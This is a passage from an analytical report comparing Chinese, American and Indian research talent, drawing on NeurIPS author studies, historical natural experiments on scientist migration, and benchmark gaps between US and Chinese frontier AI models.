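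Doctorates are a narrower measure, and most countries award them for roughly similar training. China began awarding more science and engineering doctorates than the United States in 2019. It awarded about 53,000 in 2022, compared with 45,000 in the United States in 2023 and 23,000 in India in 2021. That is about 38 per million people in China, 132 in the United States and 16 in India. In engineering and computer science combined, China awards 30,000 and the United States 15,000.

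The American figure also draws on the populations of other countries. People on temporary visas earned 38 percent of US science and engineering doctorates in 2024, and 61 percent of those in computer and information sciences. Most of them stay. About 84 percent of Chinese citizens who earned a US science or engineering doctorate between 2012 and 2014 were still in the country in 2023, as were 75 percent of Indians. Some of the talent from China's large population therefore joins the American workforce, as Allison and Schmidt argued.

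Scientific papers are easy to count but vary widely in value. In 2024, China produced 31 percent of the world's science and engineering articles, the United States 12 percent and India 7 percent. The board warns that these totals reflect what each country rewards its researchers for. They also include the output of *paper mills*, businesses that write fraudulent articles and sell places on the author list. One estimate in the survey is that this output doubles every year and a half.

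To account for quality, the board calculates the share of each country's articles that are among the 1 percent most cited in the world in their field and year. A country whose papers were of average influence would score 1 percent. In 2022, the United States scored 1.7 percent, China and the European Union 1.3 percent each, and India and Japan 1.1 percent each. China's score was up from 0.4 percent in 2006, and the US score was its lowest since that year, according to the Association of American Universities.

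Wagner (2026), in *China surpasses US in research spending*, reports that China led the world in most-cited papers by 2022, and that its 2024 output in the selective journals that the Nature Index follows was 17 percent above America's. This is compatible with the board's finding, because the board measures how likely an article is to be influential, while Wagner compares how many influential articles each country produces. Multiplying each country's 2022 score by its number of articles in 2024 gives about 14,000 highly cited papers a year for China and 7,000 for the United States, but this is a rough estimate that mixes years and methods of counting. The total is the relevant number for the theory that more researchers bring more ideas, though the rate would matter more to a student choosing a laboratory.

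Both versions have biases. The board credits an article with authors in two countries to both countries. About 41 percent of American articles have a foreign co-author, compared with 16 percent of Chinese ones, and nearly a quarter of those American articles have a co-author in China. Joint papers tend to attract more citations, so some of America's high score comes from work done with Chinese colleagues. Researchers also tend to cite people they know, often in their own country, which favours a country that publishes a million articles a year. A score can also depend as much on which papers get into the database as on a country's science. China scores 3.3 percent in the social sciences, far above any other large producer, possibly because only its strongest social science reaches the journals the database covers.

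Patent counts have the same problems. Inventors in China received about 83,000 AI patents in 2024, three quarters of the world total, and 57,000 in biotechnology. The count gives patents from every country's office equal weight, though some offices examine applications more strictly than others. On the board's measure of highly cited patents from 2021, American AI patents scored 1.73 and Chinese ones 1.36, against a world average of 1. If those scores held in 2024, China would still have had more than twice as many highly cited AI patents as the United States, because it received so many more patents. Wagner's figures for patent applications, 1.8 million for China and 603,000 for the United States, are even weaker evidence, because anyone can file an application and firms sometimes do so to collect a subsidy or obstruct a competitor.

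### Where AI researchers trained and where they work

Researchers commonly use *NeurIPS authors*, people with a paper accepted at that conference, as a stand-in for the elite of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, surveyed those from the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment's China centre did the same for the 2025 conference. They used AI tools to gather information on 10,280 of its 25,677 authors, or 40 percent, and recorded where each earned a first degree and where each worked in the year after the conference. The Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives several of the underlying head counts.

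| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at the conference | 9,617 | 25,677 |
| Authors in the study | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 13% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Share of those with an American first degree who work in the United States | about 90% | 89% |

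Ma and Yang define a researcher's "origin" as the country of their first degree. This is usually a good proxy for where someone grew up. In the United States, for example, only 6 percent of bachelor's degrees in science and engineering go to people on temporary visas. But a student from Shanghai who went to college in Boston would be counted as American.

Of the roughly 4,200 authors in the sample who work in China, 97 percent also took their first degree there. Of the 3,500 who work in the United States, only 34 percent took theirs in the United States. The other 2,300 or so studied abroad first, and many came from China. Ma and Yang found that the share of US-based authors with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points after 2022. The United States therefore came to depend more on people trained in China while more of them were choosing to stay there. Ma and Yang attribute the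 rise in staying to China's booming AI industry and to tighter American visa rules, but their data cannot separate the two effects.

Ma and Yang also report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. Each figure is the difference between the number of authors in the sample who work in a country and the number who earned their first degree there, not the number who moved that year. Adding 2,145 to the 1,369 authors with an American first degree gives 3,514, the 34 percent who work in the United States. Subtracting 1,729 from the 5,903 with a Chinese first degree gives 4,174, the 41 percent who work in China. Someone who left Beijing for California in 2005 therefore affects the figures as much as someone who left in 2024.

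Journalists have often misread another of the study's figures in the same way. For every author with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes this as people making "the opposite journey", which suggests annual traffic between the countries. The ratio compares *stocks* (the numbers of people in each place at one time), not *flows* (the numbers who move in a given period). If hardly anyone moved in either direction next year, the ratio would still be about 30 to 1.

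The 30-to-1 ratio also exaggerates the difference in attraction between the two countries. China trains 4.3 times as many of the authors as the United States, so the ratio would be 4.3 to 1 even if authors from both countries were equally likely to move to the other. Dividing 30 by 4.3 shows that an author with a Chinese first degree is about seven times as likely to be working in the United States as one with an American first degree is to be working in China. The same calculation for 2022, when the ratio was 46 to 1, gives nearly 20. The 30-to-1 ratio also depends on very few people. Only about 1,830 authors in the sample with a Chinese first degree work outside China, so no more than about 60 with an American one can be working in China. Ten more such authors would cut the ratio to about 26 to 1.

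With more than 10,000 people in the sample, chance is a small concern. Missing data is a bigger one, because Ma and Yang could place only authors whose online profiles list their education and employer. China leads by 6.4 points by workplace in the 40 percent they covered. If the United States led by a little over four points in the other 60 percent, the two countries would be level. The change since 2022 is much larger than that, but it is reliable only if the AI tools find the same kinds of people as the earlier, smaller random sample did. The 2022 baseline is also uncertain by a few points. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2022 shares as 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China.

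The sample has too many academics and too few company researchers. According to the Hindustan Times, Ma and Yang say that this distorts the picture for Europe but not for the United States or China. Their claim is hard to accept for the United States, because companies at the frontier publish less than they used to, and engineers whose work is secret don't appear in the conference programme. Google employed the most authors in 2022 and Peking University did in 2025, but this change may only reflect Google publishing less.

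"Elite" may also mean something different from what it meant in 2022. The number of authors accepted by the conference grew 2.7 times in three years, and the number of outstanding researchers is unlikely to have grown as much. If most of the new places went to people below the old standard, each country's total could change a great deal without any change in its number of top researchers.

Broader counts put China further ahead. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from Digital Science, a research data company, that give China more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the number of researchers in China grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024. Such totals depend on how much someone must publish to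 count as an AI researcher, and the theory of the very able few gives little reason to think that the size of the whole pool is what matters.

The next edition of the NeurIPS series may be less reliable because of a dispute over Chinese participation. In March 2026, the organisers published a handbook for that year's conference that linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned bodies, implying that researchers at many Chinese companies could not take part. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott. The organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). They then said that the rule covered only a narrower list, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

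By then the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) had announced that the association would stop paying for scholars to attend and would no longer recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative works. Yicai Global (2026) specifies that the second measure applies to applications for the association's own projects, so it is not a general ban, but it gives Chinese academics a reason to submit elsewhere. If a fifth of the authors based in China had stayed away in 2025 and nobody had taken their places, China's share by workplace would have been 35 percent and America's 37. The share of China-trained authors working in China would have dropped from 69 to 64 percent, because those abroad would still have been in the sample. An analyst might have mistaken that drop for a brain drain, even though nobody had moved.

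### Following individual researchers

Successive conferences involve different people, so comparing them doesn't show whether individual researchers returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang therefore followed up the 2019 sample of 675 researchers. Of these, 100 had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at an American institution in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 worked in China and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could be from about 79 to 92 percent. The sample's 87 percent is close to the 84 percent that the National Science Board found among Chinese doctorate holders in all the sciences.

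The share of China-trained authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 37 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2022, though the 2022 figure comes from the Carnegie count, which may use slightly different rules. This rise is consistent with most of the 100 researchers staying in the United States, because they belong to a generation that had already settled there. The change came among younger researchers who never left China. If the trend lasts, the American pool would shrink slowly as researchers retire and newcomers no longer replace them.

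Head counts also weight all departures equally, but a country can keep 87 percent of a group and still lose the person who would matter most to a rival. The ten who went back included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi series of open-weight models. Another founded a start-up, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

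*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of more than 200 contributors to papers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for schooling or work, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*. Only 24 percent had any tie to the United States, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year there.

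*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) is an update that also covers the company's 2025 papers. Of the contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The 80 contributors who had an American affiliation at some point were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, though one or two famous authors can raise such an average considerably. Most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States went back, and length of stay did not predict who would.

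Sheehan and Zhuang found that about one in ten went to China, and Johnston and Zegart found seven in ten. The figures differ because the samples do. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in America and checked who left. Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for a company in Hangzhou, and people who write papers for a Chinese company mostly live in China. Their study therefore cannot measure how often Chinese researchers return. It does show that a team trained almost entirely in China can produce models that compete internationally, which is evidence against the claim that only American universities supply such people. However, the quarter or so of contributors with an American tie may have supplied much of the team's experience, and author lists do not record who had the decisive ideas.

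### Population against research capacity

India has slightly more people than China, so it is the closest available test of the effect of population alone. The Hindustan Times reports that 411 authors in the Carnegie sample, about 4 percent, took their first degree in India. Only 10 percent of them now work there.

| Country of first degree | Population (millions) | Authors in the 2025 sample | Authors per million inhabitants | Share who work in that country |
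|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,400 | 5,903 | 4.2 | 69% |
| United States | 340 | 1,369 | 4.0 | 89% |
| India | 1,450 | 411 | 0.3 | 10% |
| South Korea | 52 | more than 411 | more than 7.9 | 77% |

China trains about four times as many NeurIPS authors as the United States, in line with its population, which is also about four times as large. The two countries therefore train authors at almost the same rate per inhabitant. Population explains none of China's lead over India, which has more people but about a fourteenth as many authors. A large population multiplies what a country's schools and universities achieve, and India's achieve much less at this level.

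China's population hardly changed in the three years after 2022, but the number of authors with first degrees from China rose from 2.3 to 4.3 times the number with American first degrees. Relative to population, China went from training authors at a little over half the American rate to matching it. This rise also had a cause other than population size, and most of these authors had entered university years earlier. If Chinese researchers became more likely to submit papers to this one conference, that would account for part of the rise.

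Emigration explains only the smaller part of India's low total. If India had kept 69 percent of its authors, as China did, about 280 of them would be working there, compared with 4,200 in China. India has many scientists but few people with papers at the most selective AI conference. It awards more science and engineering doctorates than any country except China and the United States, and publishes 7 percent of the world's articles, 30 percent of them in computer and information sciences. India is also poorer than China and spends less on research, so this one comparison cannot isolate the cause of the gap, but it does show that a population of 1.4 billion is not enough to produce many such authors.

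Countries with small populations can also have many AI authors. South Korea has about a twenty-eighth of India's population but has overtaken it in NeurIPS authors. It spends 5.1 percent of its national income on R&D, and its university KAIST now ranks third in the world for training these authors, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Singapore has about six million people, and two of its universities are among the 20 institutions with the most NeurIPS authors. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th place between 2022 and 2025, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th.

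Israel spends 6.8 percent of its income on R&D, the highest share in the OECD, but with about ten million people it is still not among the biggest spenders in total. Switzerland's best-known technical university, ETH Zurich, dropped out of the ranking of leading institutions in 2025, as did Oxford. ETH may have had as many authors as before, but the conference nearly tripled in size in three years, so a university with the same number of authors would fall behind. Switzerland, with nine million people, has few other universities to make up the difference.

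## Natural experiments: what happened when countries gained or lost scientists

Wars and political upheavals have created natural experiments that help estimate how much one more scientist contributes to a country, which national counts cannot show. Most of these experiments compare departments or fields within one country. This holds national income and laws constant, but makes it harder to infer the effect on the country's total output.

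### Losing people and losing buildings

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after the Nazis took power, a German law ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university staff. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. By 1941 the dismissals had removed 93 chemists, or 17 percent of those with teaching posts at German and Austrian universities, according to *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013). During the Second World War, bombs destroyed some university buildings but not others.

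Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the dismissals and the bombing to compare the value of scientists with that of buildings and equipment. In the short run, losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment cut it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, a median department would drop to about the 42nd percentile in the first case and the 48th in the second. The dismissals continued to reduce output after the effect of the bombing had faded.

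The lasting damage came through recruitment. Moser and her co-authors, who include Waldinger, summarise his other work on the dismissals as showing that departments that lost scientists later hired weaker ones. Doctoral students also did worse, but the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. Moser and colleagues also cite evidence from the life sciences that researchers gain a great deal from collaborating with a prominent scientist. Both findings can be true if prominent scientists help their co-authors but do little for other colleagues in their department.

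Laboratories probably recovered because universities could buy what they had lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy, and they interpret Waldinger's result accordingly. His result is therefore a poor guide to equipment that only one or two firms in the world can make.

The war in Ukraine is a more recent case. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, conclude that Ukrainian research output fell after the invasion mainly because of the loss of scientists, and that damage to physical capital is easier to repair. They recommend using reconstruction money to help scientists stay in research and return. Their data cover only the start of the war, so they show the immediate drop, but the claim about recovery rests on older wars.

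### German chemists in the United States

Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 went to work in the United States and 26 in Britain. Moser and colleagues asked whether the chemists who went to the United States led Americans to invent more. Chemistry suits this question because chemists usually patent their inventions, whereas the émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb produced secret knowledge and few patents.

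"German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" used US patent classes to define research fields, and found 166 classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented. Chemists who emigrated to the United States had patents in 60 of them, and the other 106 served as the comparison group. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

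This estimate would be too high if the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To check, Moser and colleagues looked at the patent classes in which all dismissed chemists, wherever they later went, had patented before 1933. Those choices could not have depended on what would later become productive in America. With this method, the estimated increase was 71 percent, so the simple comparison seems to have understated the effect. Historical accounts suggest this was because American employers kept Jewish chemists out of some of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

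The size of the effect is also uncertain, given the gap between 31 and 71 percent. The estimate shrinks most when Moser and colleagues allow each class to continue on its own earlier trend, so part of the rise may have been under way before 1933. The 60 classes treated as "émigré fields" were identified from 157 patents by only 13 of the 26 émigrés, and a few different patents would have changed which classes were included.

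The increase came from people new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American inventors already working in the fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940, and the co-inventors of those co-inventors were still patenting more in the 1950s and 1960s. A small group can thus have a large effect on a field if others follow them into it, but the full benefit may take ten or twenty years to appear.

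### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union sent a larger group of scientists abroad, and their American colleagues fared worse. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran identify 12,224 Soviet mathematicians who had published before 1990. Of these, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those who moved to the United States had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.1 for those who stayed in the Soviet Union.

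After decades of isolation, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different fields. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Some American mathematicians therefore faced many new ideas and rivals after 1991, while others were hardly affected. Borjas and Doran measured how much the earlier work of 29,392 American mathematicians overlapped with Soviet work, and compared how their output changed.

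American mathematicians whose fields overlapped more with Soviet mathematics published less after 1992. Borjas and Doran estimate that someone whose choice of fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly lost about a third of an average mathematician's output, compared with someone whose choice had no correlation with it. The highest correlation on their list of the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63. The average for American thesis advisers was 0.09, which by the same estimate implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over 17 years, or 3 percent.

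The effect on American mathematics as a whole matters more for a country's lead. Borjas and Doran predicted what the existing American mathematicians would have published without the influx, then compared that with what those mathematicians and the émigrés together did publish. The last column gives the difference, with a 95 percent margin of error calculated from their standard errors.

| Annual output | Predicted without the influx | Published by Americans | Published by émigrés | Difference between total and prediction |
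|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 (± 371) |
| Papers, 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +284 (± 326) |
| Citations, 1992–2008 | 38,195 | 36,668 | 2,945 | +1,418 (± 4,629) |

Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés filled a gap left by displaced Americans and did not greatly enlarge the total. The figures for the 1990s support this, because if the émigrés' 371 papers had simply added to the total, it would have been well above the range that the margin allows. The evidence for the longer period is much weaker, because the range runs from a small loss to a gain of 610 papers a year, which includes both zero and the full 433 papers that the émigrés wrote.

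The prediction for the 1990s is also flawed because it extends each mathematician's career path from before 1992, so every later change in American mathematics is counted as an effect of the Soviets. The Americans with the least overlap published 39 percent more than predicted, which suggests that something other than the Soviets affected their output.

The evidence for the mechanism is more convincing than the totals. American universities did not create posts for the newcomers. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the 82 best-ranked institutions. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent in 1991. Younger mathematicians were the most likely to move, often to universities that published far less, and others left research altogether.

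There were gains too. The statistician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that a Soviet visitor had helped him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Doctoral students with an émigré supervisor went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3 percent of students had an émigré supervisor, and students whose American supervisors worked in Soviet-style fields did worse. Borjas and Doran therefore estimate a small net loss.

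Soviet mathematicians could also compete with mathematicians abroad without emigrating, by taking space in international journals. Israel took in 122 émigrés, equal to 12 percent of its mathematicians, while Japan took in seven and China none. Across countries, exposed mathematicians lost more where more émigrés had settled, but they also lost more where researchers published in international journals. The study therefore measures the effects of the opening of Soviet science as well as of migration, and mathematicians in a country that had refused every visa would still have been affected to some extent.

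### Why the chemists and the mathematicians had different effects

Established Americans in the newcomers' fields did not become more productive after either the chemists or the mathematicians arrived. The two studies differ on whether a country's total output rose.

Moser and colleagues suggest that mathematicians were competing for journal pages and other resources that were fixed in the short run. Chemists faced no similar limit, since the patent office does not ration patents and firms could hire more inventors. The studies also count different people. Borjas and Doran's totals include only Americans who had published before 1990, so they omit anyone the émigrés later drew into Soviet-style mathematics. In Moser and colleagues' study, the entire gain came from such newcomers. The estimates for doctoral students are negative and cover some of the people omitted, but only those who took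 a PhD with an American or émigré supervisor.

Studies of ordinary immigration also disagree. According to Moser and colleagues' summary of two 2010 studies, Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle compared American states and found that college-educated immigrants may encourage patenting by people born in the country, while Kerr and Lincoln compared cities and found no significant effect. Both studies had to account for skilled immigrants choosing places that are already inventive. Kerr and Lincoln did this using the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. The national number of H-1B visas rises and falls with federal policy, which affects cities that depend heavily on such workers more than others. This method gives a cleaner estimate of how visa numbers affect a city, but it will miss much of immigrants' effect if their ideas spread quickly to other cities.

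### Losing contact with foreign science

A country can lose access to foreign scientists without anyone moving. When the First World War began in 1914, the Allies and the Central Powers, led by Germany, stopped exchanging journals and attending each other's conferences. Allied scientists kept up a boycott after the war. German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, so the break cut Allied researchers off from much of the most advanced research.

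Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, matched the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 with lists of the world's university scientists. The share of references to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85 percent. Scientists more likely lost track of the other side's work than stopped citing it out of spite, because spite should also have reduced citations to the enemy's pre-war papers, and those did not fall disproportionately. The titles of papers in the two camps also became less alike.

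Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on frontier research from the other camp with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work and American biologists on domestic work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination, and coined fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. ("Magnetron", a term from this period, appears 9,638 times.)

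The very best foreign research mattered most. Iaria and colleagues ranked papers by citations and found that scientists who relied on the top 1 percent lost at least twice as much output as those who relied on the top 3 percent. Scientists of above-median productivity also lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as those below the median.

The war might have hurt science in other ways, but the results hold when Iaria and colleagues allow for different shocks to each camp and field, and when they leave out chemists, who did the most weapons work. Scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die in greater numbers either. Because the study compares groups, it cannot show how much the break slowed science overall. The pace probably fell on both sides, and which side gained a lead would have depended on how much each had relied on the other.

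### Talented people who never became researchers

All these studies start with people who were already scientists, but the claim that a large population brings leadership also depends on how many talented children become scientists. Agarwal and Gaulé (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied this using the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who all attempt the same six problems for a maximum of 42 points. Their scores provide a measure of teenage ability that is comparable across countries, though Agarwal and Gaulé take no view on how much is innate and how much comes from practice.

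One study followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Higher scorers were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics and published more. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with a PhD from a top-ten mathematics department.

At the same score, however, contestants from low-income countries published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries, and received 56 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaulé roughly estimate that closing this gap would raise the total number of papers by all contestants by 10 percent and their citations by 17 percent.

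This comparison of similar people is not a natural experiment, because no outside event assigned anyone to a poor country. It probably understates the waste of talent. A contestant who reached the Olympiad had already found a teacher, a training programme and a national team, and most talented children in poor countries find none of these. A teenager who reaches a given score with little coaching may also be more able than one who had a lot. However, the study counts only mathematics, which overstates the waste by treating a contestant who became an excellent engineer or AI researcher as a loss.

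The Olympiad shows that the same talent yields less research in a poorer country, which helps explain why India's population has not made it a leading trainer of AI authors. A populous country can therefore gain a great deal by becoming richer and improving its universities, even if its population does not grow. Because each country can send only six contestants, the Olympiad cannot show how many gifted students a populous country has.

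Moving abroad may be another way to close the gap. *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Gaulé and Smith, 2021) found that Olympiad medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, after allowing for their talent as teenagers. A Cato Institute brief on the same research, *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, reports that 66 percent of contestants from developing countries dreamed of studying in the United States, but only 25 percent did so. It estimates that helping top foreign students with the cost could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42 percent.

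That is much larger than the gains from closing the income gap, but it depends on how much of the sixfold difference the move itself caused. When American universities choose whom to admit, they can see ambition, references and early research that an Olympiad score doesn't measure. If they pick the students who would have done best anywhere, bringing in more people would yield less than the comparison suggests.

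### What carries over to AI and biotechnology

The groups in these studies were small and exceptional. Twenty-six chemists and 336 mathematicians changed whole fields, but a programme that recruits 5,000 people would not necessarily have 15 times the effect of the mathematicians. The more people a country recruits, the more it has to accept less able ones, and Iaria and colleagues' results suggest that the people near the top account for most of the difference. The studies support competing hard for a few outstanding researchers more than they support maximising numbers.

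Equipment is a bigger difference between these cases and frontier AI. A mathematician in the 1990s needed an office and a library, and a bombed chemistry department could order new glassware. A frontier AI laboratory needs chips that few firms can make and that governments restrict. Waldinger found that losing people did four times as much damage as losing an equal share of physical capital, but this may not hold for AI. Losing compute could even do more damage than losing researchers if researchers are poor substitutes for compute.

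A shortage of compute could also have the effect that the shortage of university posts had when Soviet mathematicians emigrated. AI companies have expanded their staff quickly, so a newcomer need not push anyone out of a job, and in this respect AI is more like chemistry in the 1930s. But a company has only so many chips in a given month. If a brilliant recruit uses them for experiments that a colleague would otherwise have run, the company gains only to the extent that the recruit's experiments are better. This effect should be small when a company is buying chips as fast as it hires, but it could be large in a country that cannot buy enough of them.

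The evidence on discovery is more directly relevant to biotechnology. The émigrés in Moser and colleagues' study included biochemists, and the clearest example in the study of isolation is the American biochemists who lost contact with Germany. Both cases suggest that people and access to foreign work matter a good deal for early research. None of the studies covers clinical trials.

The chemists who fled Germany could not safely return while the Nazis ruled, so Germany lost their skills to the United States for at least that long. Chinese AI researchers can return, and a few who did have founded or joined leading companies. When a researcher moves to Beijing after six years in California, the United States has benefited from the work done in those years, but China gets the experience. Studies of refugees will therefore overstate what the host country keeps when migrants can go home.

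Isolation may also work differently today. Iaria and colleagues note that frontier research is physically much easier to get hold of than in the early twentieth century, and that the main difficulty now is finding the best work among millions of papers. A conference boycott does much less harm if everyone can still read the papers online. Secrecy is a closer parallel to the war years. When companies stop publishing how they built their best models, researchers elsewhere lose access to the small share of work that was most useful to them, whichever country they live in.

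## Frontier AI models compared with the people, money and chips behind them

The work of the émigré chemists can be measured by counting patents, and that of the Soviet mathematicians by counting papers. AI laboratories publish less than they used to, but most of them sell or give away their models, so outsiders can run the same tests on American and Chinese models. The gap between the best American and Chinese models can then be compared with the researchers, money and compute behind them.

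### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. This widely quoted figure is based on votes at the Arena, a website where visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena's operators turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, had 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

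That percentage means nothing, because the rating scale has no natural zero. Only the difference between two ratings carries information:

chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference in points, and a d of 39 gives a chance of about 56 percent. If the operators added 1,000 points to every rating, the chance would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4 percent.

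A win rate of 56 percent is still a narrow lead, since voters would prefer the Chinese model 44 times in 100, excluding ties. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model was only five points behind the best American one, so voters would have been almost evenly split. But the Arena measures which answer visitors like, so if both models handle most visitors' questions well, the votes cannot show which would do better on a problem that takes an expert a week. Stanford HAI also warns that companies may be able to test several versions of a model on the site, and that training on Arena-style data raises a model's rating.

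Estimates of the American lead over China in AI performance are calculated in different ways and should not be combined into one trend. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes a fall to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the older figures are differences in scores on other tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, after a year in which it averaged 10 to 15 percent, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The American lead in the spring of 2026 was therefore either under 3 percent or around 10 percent, depending on the estimate. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a gap of about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record.

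### How many months behind

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tasks from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It assumes that a model's odds of solving a task depend only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Each 200-point increase in ability triples the odds of success.

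In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are roughly 13 times V4's, so on tasks that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had matched models only two months old.

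| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

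V4 is close to Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and far behind on the others. The questions in the first three are public, and on the science and mathematics tests the leading models have little room left to improve. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and only a few outside testers can access the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used, so a developer could not easily train on either. This pattern doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because the tests where V4 lagged are also harder and less familiar.

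CAISI has a stake in the result. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. In its favour, CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. However, outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench result because CAISI has not published the test.

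Epoch AI, an independent research institute, reaches a similar figure. On its Capabilities Index, American companies developed every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI found a lag of three months in October 2025, and of four months and eight index points in May 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier advances by about 14 points a year. At that rate, eight points would normally take nearly seven months to cover, so the May 2026 gap looks larger in points than in months.

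Studies disagree partly because they measure at different times. Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model every six months, and each one matches an American model released four months earlier. The lag is four months on release day and grows to ten just before the next release, averaging seven. An analyst who measures only on release days will report a lag of four months, which is as correct as the seven-month average.

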